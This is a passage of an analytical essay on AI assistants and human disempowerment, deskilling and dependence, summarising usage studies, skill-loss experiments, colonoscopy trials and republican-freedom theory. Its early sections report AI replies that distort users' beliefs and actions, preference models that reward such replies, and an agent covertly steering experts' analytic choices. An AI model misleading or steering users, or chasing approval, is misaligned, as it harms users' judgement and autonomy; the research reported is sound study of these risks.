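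Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that potential disempowerment had become actual. Users appeared to have adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and to have acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some regretted sending messages the AI had written, with comments such as "it wasn't me". The study found no signs of actual disempowerment involving value judgements. These figures are probably too low, because people who regret following advice may not return to tell the chatbot, and people who still hold a false belief have no reason to express regret.

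### More flagged conversations, and better ratings

Sharma and colleagues studied change over time using more than 500,000 conversations from October 2024 to November 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the period, with a sharp increase around June 2025.

Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 came out around that time, but the rise took several months, so their release cannot fully explain it. Users may also have become more willing to discuss personal troubles, or more vulnerable people may have started giving feedback. Sensitive subjects did become more common in the sample, but the rates also increased within those subjects, so the change in subjects cannot fully explain the rise either.

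Better models could by themselves raise the share of rated conversations that have disempowerment potential. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations a month, of which 30 have disempowerment potential and 400 are complaints about faulty code. If a new model writes better code and 300 of the complaints disappear, the share rises from 3% (30 of 1,000) to 4.3% (30 of 700). Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the trend to any single cause.

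For each of the three kinds of distortion, users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for it. Users who appeared to have acted against their values gave a thumbs up less often than average, but expressing regret was one of the signs used to identify them, so their low ratings are unsurprising. Users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings. Training models only to earn approval could therefore make the problem worse.

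Companies often train assistants with a preference model, which predicts which answers people will like. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 invented conversations designed to elicit disempowering replies from an assistant. Choosing the replies it scored highest barely changed the share that were disempowering.

One of these conversations shows how hard it is to decide what should count as disempowerment. At one o'clock, a tired user who hasn't eaten and has a report due at five asks the assistant to decide what he should do. One reply tells him to eat, rest for ten minutes and then work for 45. The other gives similar advice but leaves the decision to him. The automated grader classed only the first reply as disempowering, and the preference model gave that reply the higher score. Many people would see nothing wrong with either reply. Sharma and colleagues themselves say that deference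 is disempowering only if it distorts a person's beliefs, judgements or actions. A user who asks for a simple instruction about lunch may be acting on his values.

### What a single conversation cannot show

The study has no comparison group, so it cannot show how many users would have reached the same false beliefs after talking to a friend or searching the web. It also cannot show whether anyone's judgement got worse over time, because it did not follow users across conversations.

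Small changes could add up over many conversations. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models a person's reliance as the share of her behaviour that follows an AI system's advice. In each round, reliance grows by a fraction of the part of her behaviour that is still independent, and a fraction of her existing reliance fades. If these fractions are 5% and 2%, and she starts with no reliance, she follows the advice 5% of the time after one round, 37% after ten and 63% after thirty. No round adds more than five percentage points, so a researcher who looked at only one round would see little change.

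Oberman also uses driving directions as an example, but reaches a different conclusion from Sharma and colleagues. A driver checks an assistant's directions at first, then stops because they are usually right. A year later, she follows them turn by turn and could not work out the route herself. Her goals are the same, but on Oberman's account she has lost power even if every direction was correct, because he defines power as what a person can guarantee whatever the adviser tells her. On Sharma and colleagues' definition, she is not disempowered as long as she understands her situation and the journey fits her values. Oberman's model describes what could happen and provides no evidence about how quickly real people come to rely on AI.

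A study could follow the same users over many sessions to distinguish choosing to rely on AI from surrendering judgement to it. *Beyond Feeling Better* (2026), a proposal for research on emotional support from AI, suggests recording whether a person freely sought or accepted guidance, whether her own goals shaped it, and whether she evaluated the guidance before using it. The tired user would probably meet the first two criteria.

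### A coin flip in an analyst's software

Experiments can show whether AI changes people's judgement. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026), Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference to analyse data with an AI agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. The analysis involved four decisions, each with two defensible options. A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for it. The participants did not know this.

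They chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. This could happen if 72% of choices followed the coin and the other 28% were independent of it, because half of the independent choices, or 14% of the total, would match the agent's option by luck. The effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 percentage points, and could have been due to chance.

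More than half of the participants rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Yet 77% repeated the agent's arguments when justifying their choices, and only 15% mentioned the agent.

The result suggests that the Claude.ai study, which found little disempowerment potential in technical work, may underestimate AI's influence there. But both options were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake, and an analyst who accepts a good argument has not acted against her values. To show that her judgement was distorted, researchers would need to know what she would have concluded after considering the arguments for both options. The participants used Claude Code (Anthropic, *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls*, 2026), so this evidence also comes from one company's product.

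### Sound judgement and fewer options

A capability theorist would object that a person can judge well and still lose power. Suppose the council in the forest example lets an AI system decide planning applications and stops reading public comments. The resident knows about the endangered species, wants to protect them and writes a comment saying what she thinks. She meets all three of Sharma and colleagues' conditions, but she can no longer affect the decision.

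Sharma and colleagues accept this consequence. In their example, a person who values deep friendships understands her situation and invests in her relationships, but lives too far from her friends to keep those friendships deep. They do not consider her situationally disempowered, although a capability theorist would say she lacks a capability she values.

Measures of capability can miss cases where a person keeps her options but her judgement is distorted. If the council did read comments, a resident whom an AI system had misled about the forest would still have a real opportunity to take part. A capability index could record the harm to her judgement by including practical reason, which is already on Nussbaum's list. Distorted judgement would then be one entry among several, and a person could not make up for losing options by reasoning well about the few that remained.

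The choice of measure also affects which remedies look promising. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) compares an existing set of lessons about AI with Sharma and colleagues' categories. The lessons correspond most closely to the three kinds of distortion and less closely to attachment, reliance and treating AI as an authority. Even if such lessons improved people's judgement, they would not make a council read its residents' comments.

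Sharma and colleagues see a link between distorted judgement and the wider loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. They expect people to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before competing with AI systems working alone. If these teams are more efficient but their human members' judgement is distorted, more and more important work may fail to reflect human values.

But they describe gradual disempowerment as more permanent and structural, and write that it could happen with or without much situational disempowerment. They leave the narrowing of people's options to future research. Even if the rates on Claude.ai stayed the same for ten years, people could lose most of their influence over the economy and the state in that time.

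## Does losing a skill matter while the tool still works?

Sharma and colleagues count a lost skill as disempowering only if a person's judgement or actions depend on it. This leaves open which skills count. The bookkeeper has slowed to 15 accounts a week without her tool, but she finishes 50 with it. Some people would say she has lost nothing she still uses. Others expect that someone who can no longer do a job herself will eventually be unable to tell whether the tool is doing it well.

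### Long division

A blog post by carlolc, *No, AI won't deskill students*, uses the calculator to defend the relaxed view. Few people could now confidently do long division on paper, but they no longer need to, so they lost nothing they still had a use for. Supporters of this view would enter 50 accounts in the bookkeeper's capability set and ignore the 15. They would say that her clients want correct accounts, and that how she produces them matters no more than whether she types or writes by hand.

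Research on older tools gives this view some support. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader et al., 2026) cites two meta-analyses, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which using calculators improved students' operational and problem-solving skills. It also cites a meta-analysis of 57 studies with more than 400,000 older adults, in which people who used technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. The finding about older adults is weaker evidence, because people whose memory is failing may stop using computers.

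But the calculator is an easy case, because it is almost never wrong and its user has already decided which numbers to divide. Margondai and colleagues point out that earlier tools took over storage and calculation but left people to compose their own thoughts, whereas generative AI composes too. A tool that drafts accounts, for example, also classifies each payment as a business or private expense. The bookkeeper needs to know some accounting to choose a good tool, to notice when a draft is wrong, and to change how the accounts are kept when a client's business changes.

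Someone who relies on a tool may not need to know as much as she once did, because checking can take less skill than doing. A shopper who sees 2,500 on a calculator instead of 250 can tell from a rough estimate that something is wrong, even if she can't do the division on paper. The dispute therefore depends partly on the factual question of whether people who stop doing a task can still check it.

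### A core of fundamental skills

*The fundamental skills approach to deskilling* (2026), a conference abstract, proposes a way to decide which skills to protect. It contrasts a robot vacuum cleaner and a pocket calculator, which seem harmless, with relying on a language model to choose whom to date or to write one's first academic essay. The proposal is to protect the skills that make up individual or collective autonomy:

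- general capacities for making informed decisions over the course of a life
- skills for reaching and maintaining democratic decisions
- capacities that AI cannot simulate in the first place, such as moral cognition

The abstract lists four arguments for this view. One is that an electromagnetic pulse could disable electronic devices, an argument that matters only if the tools might fail. The other three, based on unhealthy dependence, the value of autonomy and the right to an open future, can apply while the tools work. Philosophers usually discuss the right to an open future in connection with children. A child who never learns to build an argument may find some careers and ways of life closed to her as an adult, even if a language model writes all her essays well.

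The part about what AI cannot simulate helps less to settle this dispute. If AI cannot make moral judgements, it is not a reliable tool for making them, and both sides would object to people relying on it. The general capacity to make informed decisions is more useful but hard to define. It surely includes reading comprehension and enough arithmetic to compare two loans, but it is less clear whether a small business owner must be able to read her own accounts.

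### Why people might stop practising

*AI deskilling is a structural problem* (Ferdman, 2025) argues that relying on people to keep worthwhile skills by choosing to practise them puts too much of the burden on individuals. Ferdman accepts that people may lose skills such as hunting, basket-weaving or even coding without harm, but she is concerned with the core human capacities to know, to create, to form meaningful relationships and to exert one's will.

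The philosopher Ferdman argues that people build a capacity through long practice, making mistakes and correcting them. They usually also need other people to show them how to do something and why it is worth doing well. Whether they get this practice depends on their surroundings, which encourage some activities and discourage others, as a library encourages reading. AI can take over the routine tasks on which people would have practised. If it also discourages them from finding other opportunities to practise, Ferdman calls the environment capacity-hostile.

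The process can then reinforce itself. People who have developed a capacity only superficially don't learn to value mastering it, so they have little reason to practice more. Once enough people are in this position, newcomers will struggle to find anyone to learn from. People would have to be "virtuous superheroes", a phrase Ferdman borrows, to resist this alone.

Ferdman doesn't object to all automation, and mentions the washing machine as a relief from drudgery. She worries about the cumulative effect of automating writing, searching, planning, navigation and decisions at the same time. Her main example is an AI personal assistant that organises its users' lives. Asking it to arrange a day's appointments does little harm, and users who spend the free time exercising their capacities elsewhere may lose nothing. But if the assistant proposes most of their plans, they come to follow plans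 rather than make them. Sharma and colleagues would not consider these users disempowered if the plans fit their values perfectly. On Ferdman's account, they still get less practice at settling on goals, coping with surprises and taking responsibility when a plan fails.

This argument fits awkwardly with the capability approach, which counts a real opportunity even if a person never takes it. Ferdman wants environments to encourage people to use their capacities, not just allow them to. A defender of free choice could call this paternalistic, since an adult may have good reasons to let software plan her week. But people may lose the opportunity to do something difficult if they go years without practice. Someone who has not planned anything for a decade may be free to start again but unable to do it well. An employer or a statistical office could therefore record how much unassisted practice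 people still get, such as the number of accounts a trainee prepares from start to finish. A fall in practice would be an early warning, but it would not prove that anyone had lost an ability.

### Fractions, essays and a missing assistant

The word "deskilling" covers at least three things. An experienced bookkeeper who no longer prepares accounts by hand may lose the skill. A trainee who starts with the tool may never acquire it. Or either of them may have the skill but try less hard when the tool is off. The distinction matters because a refresher course might help the experienced bookkeeper, better teaching might help the trainee, and someone who has stopped trying may need only a reason to make an effort.

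*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with Americans recruited online. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems. A random group had GPT-5 in a sidebar. It already had the solution to each problem, so participants in this group could type "answer?" and receive it. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three more problems. Participants could skip any problem.

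The second experiment repeated this with a better design. The third used reading comprehension questions, five for practice and three for the final test.

| Final test, without AI | People analysed | Solved: AI group | Solved: control group | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
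| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably an overestimate. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but weak participants who had the assistant could reach three by copying its answers. In the second experiment, they based exclusions on a pretest taken without AI, and the gap shrank to six points. The difference in skipping in that experiment was small enough to be due to chance.

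These experiments partly measured effort. In the reading experiment, the AI group solved 13 percentage points fewer questions than the control group. Its skip rate was about seven points higher and its wrong-answer rate about six points higher, so roughly half of the gap came from questions people did not really attempt. Liu and colleagues counted an answer within five seconds as a skip, because nobody could have read the text in that time. Some of the wrong answers may reflect low effort too. In the fraction experiments, pay did not depend on correct answers and skipping carried no penalty, so people might persist more when the result matters to them.

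Adults are unlikely to have forgotten how to add fractions in a session of about 15 minutes. The control group had just solved the practice problems themselves and seen the correct solution whenever they made a mistake, so much of the gap between the groups may come from practice that the AI group missed. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the assistant, so they do not know whether the effect would last even a few hours.

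How people used the assistant seemed to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used it to get answers, and they later solved 65% of the test problems. Those who had mainly asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, almost the same as the control group. The groups had similar pretest scores, but people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for hints may have been more interested in learning.

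An experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025), summarised in Trattner's *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), provides better evidence on this point because it compared two kinds of AI assistance for high-school students practising mathematics. Students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did better during practice than students without AI, but worse once they had to work alone. A version that acted as a tutor and supported students' own work largely avoided this harm. The same underlying technology can thus affect learning differently, which is consistent with Ferdman's emphasis on environments rather than willpower.

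### When assisted scores flatter the learner

Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, measured how well people solved logic puzzles before, during and after a 20-minute phase in which some of them could get help. The 124 participants, all with at least an undergraduate degree, had to put six objects in order using five clues. In the middle phase, 42 participants chosen at random had no help, while the other 82 could give up a small number of points, set at either a low or a high level, to see the correct position of one object. This help came from a simulated AI that was always right.

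Participants who had used the assistance later placed 3.42 objects correctly per minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for everyone else. When Wu and colleagues used scores from the middle phase to predict this later performance, they overestimated it by 0.22 objects per minute for people who had used assistance and underestimated it by 0.15 for people who hadn't. The two errors had to roughly balance because the same formula covered everyone. The result shows that a given score meant less unaided ability if the person had earned it with help.

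Nearly all participants improved, so the experiment does not show that anyone lost a skill. In the randomised comparison, performance rose by 1.95 objects per minute without assistance, 1.66 with expensive assistance and 1.32 with cheap assistance, but these differences could easily be due to chance. Of the 82 people who could ask for help, 33 never did, and they may have differed from the others in other ways.

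After the researchers accounted for initial ability, the share of time people spent reasoning on their own before asking for help predicted how much they improved, but the number of requests did not. One extra minute of independent work, out of 20, was associated with about 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers later. An employer who counts how often trainees open an AI tool could therefore miss how long they think before opening it, which is what matters for learning.

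Programmers can miss out on learning in the same way. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin at Anthropic, in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task and then took a quiz on what they had learned. All of them could search the web and read instructions, and half also had an AI assistant. The average quiz score was 50% with the assistant and 67% without it. The engineers in the AI group did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors, a skill they would need to check an AI system's code. The quiz covered material they had only just met, so their lower scores were not due to forgetting.

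Evidence over longer periods is less certain. Trattner summarises a working paper in which Strömberg and colleagues (2026) followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students for 30 months. After adopting AI, students got higher marks for homework but lower marks in closed-book exams, and the estimated harm extended to entrance examinations. Students were not assigned to AI at random, so the estimates depend on assumptions about how early and late adopters would have developed without it.

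Not every experiment finds a loss of skill. Karny and colleagues (2024) found that people did better on a decision-making task with AI assistance, and detected neither a loss of skill nor a lasting benefit once the assistance was removed. Together, these studies are reasonably strong evidence that people who get ready answers learn less, at least in the short run, but much weaker evidence that AI destroys skills people already have.

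### Accountants, pilots and skills people once had

Losing an established skill is harder to study because it may take years. Scientific American reports one clear case, which did not involve modern AI. In 2018, Tapani Rinta-Kahila published a study of accountants who had used an automated accounting system continuously for more than a decade. When the system was taken away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

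The accountants' case is consistent with the relaxed view, since they managed for ten years without those tasks, but the evidence on pilots is harder to reconcile with it. According to Margondai and colleagues, research on cockpit automation finds that pilots largely keep their manual flying skills but get worse at keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. If other professions follow the same pattern, people may lose the skills they need to supervise a tool before they lose the skills they would need to take over from it.

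### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

Colonoscopy is a useful test case because doctors' performance is easy to measure. They look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and the share of examinations in which they find at least one is an accepted measure of quality. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system to mark possible growths on the screen, then used it only on some days.

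The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, 795 in the three months before the system was introduced and 648 in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. All 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so the drop was not due to beginners failing to learn. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of clinical deskilling only in this study.

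Critics have raised several objections to treating it as proof:

- **Few doctors.** With only 19, a few individuals can affect the result, and some performed few examinations.
- **Different patients.** The later patients were slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely, but more of them were men, which makes adenomas more likely. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower than before.
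- **More work.** Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Including examinations with AI, the total rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully.
- **No record of inspection time.** The researchers could not check whether doctors had spent less time looking.
- **Secondary outcomes.** Neither the average number of adenomas per examination nor the number of advanced ones fell significantly.

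Margondai and colleagues find it hard to reconcile a real loss of skill with the lack of a significant fall in secondary outcomes. But the average number of adenomas found per examination did fall by about 20%, from 0.54 to 0.43. This is almost the same proportion as the fall in the detection rate, though the data varied too much to rule out chance. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, hardly changed, at 0.062 before and 0.063 after, so patients may have lost less than the fall in the detection rate suggests.

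Before the AI arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they found them in 25.3% of examinations on days when the AI was on, 2.9 percentage points more than on days without it over the same three months. A hospital that compared only those days would credit the AI with a gain and would not see that the earlier rate was higher. After adjustment, the difference between 28.4% and 25.3% could be due to chance, but if it is real, the AI didn't make up for what the doctors had lost.

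The tool appears to have done better elsewhere. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) covers more than 334,000 colonoscopies in the US Veterans Health Administration. It compared 42 randomly selected facilities that received AI devices with 97 that did not, and AI increased detection whatever the doctor's level of skill. This is good evidence of how well doctors perform with AI, but the study did not measure how they would perform alone.

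### What happened in Norway after the AI was gone

A newer trial tested doctors after they had stopped using AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

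| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors did better while they had AI. Neither group performed significantly better or worse after using AI than before, so the trial found no lasting loss or gain of skill.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that this is compatible with the Polish result, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and the effect may disappear once doctors stop using it. That would make sense if the Polish doctors had been looking less carefully rather than losing the ability to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues also suspect that reliance on AI leaves doctors less motivated and focused when they work without it.

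The Norwegian trial does not prove that experienced doctors keep their skills. Its margin of error allows for a fall in their detection rate from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. The trial also had no group of doctors who never used AI. The inexperienced doctors were still learning during the years-long trial, so their ordinary progress could have hidden some harm. Several of them performed few examinations in the last phase, and the measure leaves out polyps smaller than 5 millimetres.

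A three-year study at a single centre is closer to the Polish situation. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), Pedersen and colleagues installed AI in half of the examination rooms and split patients equally between rooms with and without it. They report that detection without AI did not decline, and that doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster. But they caution that doctors may improve over three years for other reasons.

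Some evidence also suggests that AI need not prevent beginners from learning. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better on measures of quality than doctors with conventional training. The study included only six doctors, so differences in talent could explain the result. A trainee may also learn where to look when the AI marks a possible polyp, whereas a student given the finished answer to a fraction problem has nothing left to do.

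Together, the newer clinical studies suggest that a few months of AI use is less likely to cause permanent skill loss than the Polish result alone implied. They do not rule out a decline after ten years, or a loss of attention that lasts as long as doctors keep using AI.

### Testing with the tool on and off

Many of these disagreements arise because researchers compared different things. Trattner proposes measuring two effects separately. The first is the immediate effect of having the tool, which investigators can find by randomly switching it on for some tasks and off for others. The second is the effect of past use, which they can find by later testing users without the tool and comparing them with people who practised differently.

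Trattner illustrates the distinction with hypothetical people who practise checking factual claims with AI. They later judge 70% of new claims correctly on their own, the same share as people who practised without AI, while people who did not practise get 60%. In a test straight after practice, having the AI available raises the first group's score by 20 percentage points. They depend on the AI for part of their performance, but practising with it left them no worse at judging claims alone than practising without it would have.

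The gap between assisted and unaided ability can also grow because the tool has improved, even if nobody has lost any skill. Suppose a firm gives an AI tool to a random half of its bookkeepers and tests everyone a year later. The table shows the percentage of entries they get right.

| Group and test | At the start | One year later |
|---|---|---|
| Tool users, tool on | 90 | 95 |
| Tool users, tool off | 80 | 74 |
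| Comparison group, no tool | 80 | 78 |

The gap between the users' assisted and unaided scores has grown from 10 points to 21. Five of the extra 11 points come from higher assisted scores and six from lower unaided scores. But the comparison group's score also fell by two points, perhaps because the second test was harder, so the firm should attribute only four points of the six-point decline to using the tool.

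The firm should also use new entries each time, because people may remember old ones, and vary the order in which they work with and without the tool. Trattner recommends waiting a week or two after practice before testing, and testing again later if the question is about months or years. The firm should decide in advance how small a difference it would treat as unimportant, because failing to find a significant decline does not show that there was none.

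The firm could test whether people are merely trying less hard by paying a random half of each group for every correct entry. If payment closed the gap between tool users and the comparison group, the users would still have the skill; otherwise, they would probably have lost some of it. Trainees need a separate comparison, between those who learn with the tool and those who learn without it, because they can't lose a skill they haven't yet learned.

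### A result that could settle the dispute

Someone who thinks long division is obsolete already accepts that people have forgotten how to do it, so proof that people get worse at working alone would not settle the dispute. But evidence that losing the unaided skill makes people worse at using the tool would count against her view.

An experiment could test this with bookkeepers who all use the same AI tool. For two years, a random half would spend one morning a week preparing accounts without it. The researchers would first check that this group was now better at unaided work than the other group, because otherwise the experiment couldn't test the effect of losing the skill. They would then test everyone with the tool on. They could plant errors in the tool's drafts, ask each bookkeeper to choose between a good tool and a worse one, and give her a client whose business had changed so that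 last year's instructions no longer produced correct accounts.

If both groups did equally well on these tests, within a margin set in advance, the lost skill would be redundant in the way long division is. If the group without practice caught fewer errors or chose worse tools, the loss would have reduced what its members could do even with the tool, and supporters of the relaxed view would have to count it too. The experiments with fractions, reading and logic puzzles measured unaided work, so they do not answer this question. The programmers' difficulty in diagnosing errors and the experience of pilots are indirect reasons to expect some harm.

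The answer may differ between skills and change as tools improve. A tool that makes fewer mistakes needs less checking, but people may be worse at spotting the mistakes that remain, as in the face recognition experiment. Researchers would have to repeat the test with new tools and include rare, difficult errors as well as obvious ones.

No such experiment could refute Ferdman's claim that exercising certain capacities is part of a good life, because that is a claim about value. People who agree with her would want an index to record unaided thinking and planning even if everyone supervised AI perfectly. Ferdman could accept the loss of bookkeeping skill, so what the index should record about it would depend on the experiment's result. If practice made no difference to supervision, the bookkeeper's 50 accounts would be an adequate measure of her ability while the tool worked. Otherwise, the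 index would also need her unaided score and the share of planted errors she catches.

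## Does an ability count if someone else can withdraw it?

Even if the bookkeeper's tool works perfectly, the company that runs it could cut off her access, raise the price beyond what she can pay, or replace the model with one that handles her clients' accounts badly. She would then finish 15 accounts a week, ten fewer than before she adopted the tool. Anyone measuring her capabilities has to decide whether to count finishing 50 accounts a week as her own ability or as something the company currently lets her do.

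### Reading through a relative

A similar question arises about abilities that people have through family and friends. Foster and Handy call these external capabilities, meaning abilities to function that depend on a direct relationship with another person. For example, a woman who cannot read can still learn what a new clinic offers if her daughter reads her the leaflet.

Foster and Handy treat abilities that depend on someone else's help as real but less secure than a person's own. The helper may refuse, and some helpers are better than others. Help can also encourage or discourage learning. A mother who teaches her children hygiene keeps them healthy now and prepares them to look after themselves, but someone whose relative always reads for her may see little reason to learn to read.

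AI assistance does not meet the definition of an external capability, because no second person is involved, though it has some of these features. Foster and Handy describe a farmer who looks up crop prices on his own internet connection and passes them on to his neighbour. Only the neighbour's access to the prices is an external capability. They class the farmer's access as individual or perhaps socially created, although he would lose it too if his provider cut him off. The bookkeeper is in the farmer's position, and her ability would be external only if someone else, such as a colleague, ran the tool for her.

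Sen's broader category of "socially dependent individual capability" fits better. LibreTexts' *Collective capabilities*, by the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns, explains this as a capability that one person enjoys but needs others to realise. Almost every ability in a modern economy meets that description, though. Robeyns points out that even learning a foreign language takes a teacher, or at least books and recordings that somebody else made. A measure of insecurity also has to account for how easily the others could stop helping.

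### Volunteers and servants

Pettit thinks that an ability is not a capability if someone else can withdraw it at will. He imagines an oil-rich ruler who decides, perhaps on a whim, to spend his fortune on his poor subjects. They get plentiful food, excellent teachers, subsidised helicopters and treatment in the best foreign hospitals. The ruler will probably continue, and his subjects are free to use his gifts or not. Pettit says that they have good prospects but no real capability, because nothing obliges the ruler to go on. If a master's favour were enough to make people free, he argues, people with a hostile master could free themselves by learning to flatter him.

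Pettit's view belongs to the republican tradition in political philosophy, which understands freedom as non-domination. A person is free in this sense if nobody has the power to interfere in her choices arbitrarily, meaning without having to be guided by her interests. A slave whose kind master never interferes is therefore still unfree, because the master has that power.

Sen's *Reply* (2001) answers Pettit with three cases of a disabled person that differ only in who helps her to leave the house. Qizilbash quotes them in full in *Some Reflections on Capability and Republican Freedom*.

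| Case | Capability to go out | Republican freedom to go out |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody helps her | no | no |
| Willing volunteers always help her | yes | no |
| Well-paid servants have to obey her | yes | yes |

A plain capability measure gives the second and third cases the same score, because she can go out whenever she wants in both. A measure of non-domination gives those two cases different scores, but it scores the first and second the same, even though she is stuck at home only in the first. Sen concludes that the two ideas capture different aspects of freedom and that neither should replace the other.

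The bookkeeper falls somewhere between the second and third cases. She pays for her tool, as the employer pays the servants, but she may have no way to make the company keep serving her. If she ran a model on her own computer, she would be closer to the third case.

### Nora and her husband

Pettit's main example is Nora, the heroine of Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband, Torvald, lets her do almost anything a woman of her time could do. He forbids her macaroons, but she can hide them in her skirts. In Pettit's terms, Nora has free rein but is not free, because Torvald can withdraw his permission whenever he pleases.

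Qizilbash argues that capability theorists have their own reasons to worry about Nora. At the end of the play she tells Torvald that she has never been happy, and that she came to share his tastes or pretended to. Her contentment was therefore poor evidence that her life was going well. She leaves him partly to educate herself. Qizilbash reads this as a wish to expand her capabilities as well as to escape domination.

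He also proposes that capability theorists could tell Sen's second and third cases apart by counting self-respect as a valued functioning, alongside moving around. If the disabled woman cannot respect herself while she depends on volunteers, she has one fewer capability than she would with paid servants. Nussbaum's list already includes the social bases of self-respect, so an index built on it could record the difference without relying on Pettit's theory.

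This repair works only if dependence damages self-respect, and with AI it may not. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, asked ten heavy users in South Korea to do without language models for four working days. Some found it embarrassing to ask other people for help instead. One feared being thought a "finger prince" or "finger princess", Korean slang for someone who bothers others with easily searchable questions. If people feel less beholden to a chatbot than to a colleague, adding self-respect to the index could make dependence on AI look like an improvement. An analyst could avoid this by recording the conditions instead of the feeling, such as whether the company has to give reasons for closing an account, but she would then be measuring something very close to domination.

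AI can also free people from each other's power. A woman whose phone reads her letters aloud no longer has to stay on good terms with the relative who used to read them. Pettit worries that disabled people who desperately need a particular helper will put up with petty interference rather than complain. Nussbaum considers some one-sided dependence an unavoidable part of human life, and Pettit objects only to dependence that leaves one person at another's mercy. An analyst should therefore ask whom a person used to rely on before counting their reliance on an AI company as a loss.

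### Discounting for the risk of withdrawal

One way to handle insecurity is to treat it as a risk. Let p be the share of weeks in which the bookkeeper does not have her tool. She finishes 50 accounts in a week with it and 15 in a week without it, so her expected weekly output is

50 × (1 − p) + 15 × p = 50 − 35p

This is higher than her old output of 25 if p is below 25/35, or about 0.71. She could lose the tool in seven weeks out of ten and still finish slightly more on average than before she had it. Even if she completely forgot how to prepare accounts, the break-even point would fall only to 0.5, because the tool doubled her output.

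Judged by her worst week, the tool has made her worse off, since she now finishes 15 accounts when it fails and used to finish 25. The harm may be greater if she has taken on enough clients to fill a 50-account week, because she then leaves 35 accounts unfinished when the tool fails. The average also doesn't show whether the bad weeks are spread out or consecutive. Losing the tool for five weeks in every 50 gives the same p as losing it for one whole year in ten, but the long interruption is far more likely to ruin her business.

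Pettit would reject the discount, however an analyst calculated it. He says the ruler's subjects depend on his favour "however probable it may be" that he will keep giving it. For the bookkeeper, the formula gives 50 accounts when p is zero, whether she owns the tool or a company could take it away but never will. For Pettit, the wrong is the company's power to withdraw the tool, and p measures only how likely the company is to use that power.

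The company's power to withdraw the tool can affect her even if the company never uses it. The tool added 25 accounts a week when she could finish 25 alone, and it adds 35 now that she can finish only 15. If she has no alternative, the company can raise its price by up to the value of those ten additional accounts a week. She may also hesitate to complain about faults, much as the ruler's subjects might flatter him. A rival tool that she could start using immediately would remove most of this power.

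### How often AI services fail

Ordinary outages are too short to change the result much. Zahn (2026), in *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*, puts downtime over 90 days at 8 hours for ChatGPT and 13 hours for Claude. Thirteen hours is 0.6% of the period, which would reduce the bookkeeper's expected output from 50 accounts to 49.8.

Broader definitions give larger figures. IsDown's *AI systems status report January 2026* counts 24 incidents at Anthropic that month, averaging 221 minutes and totaling about 89 hours. Most involved higher error rates in particular models, so many users could presumably keep working. If the bookkeeper had lost her tool for all 89 hours, 12% of the month, her expected output would still be about 46 accounts a week.

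The trend in outages is less reassuring. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports an analysis by Ookla, a company that tracks internet performance. Ookla counted the days on which a service received more than ten times its usual number of problem reports. Across four major AI apps, the number of such days rose from six in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, so most of the increase came from one supplier.

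Short outages can disrupt professional work. Researchers at Singapore Management University studied ChatGPT outages during American stock market hours in 2023 and found that trading volume fell by roughly 10%. For comparison, they cite earlier research in which a power cut affecting 0.5% of electricity customers reduced share turnover by 3% to 7% on its first full day. Investors may simply have waited for ChatGPT to come back, so the fall in trading volume does not show that they were unable to analyse shares without it.

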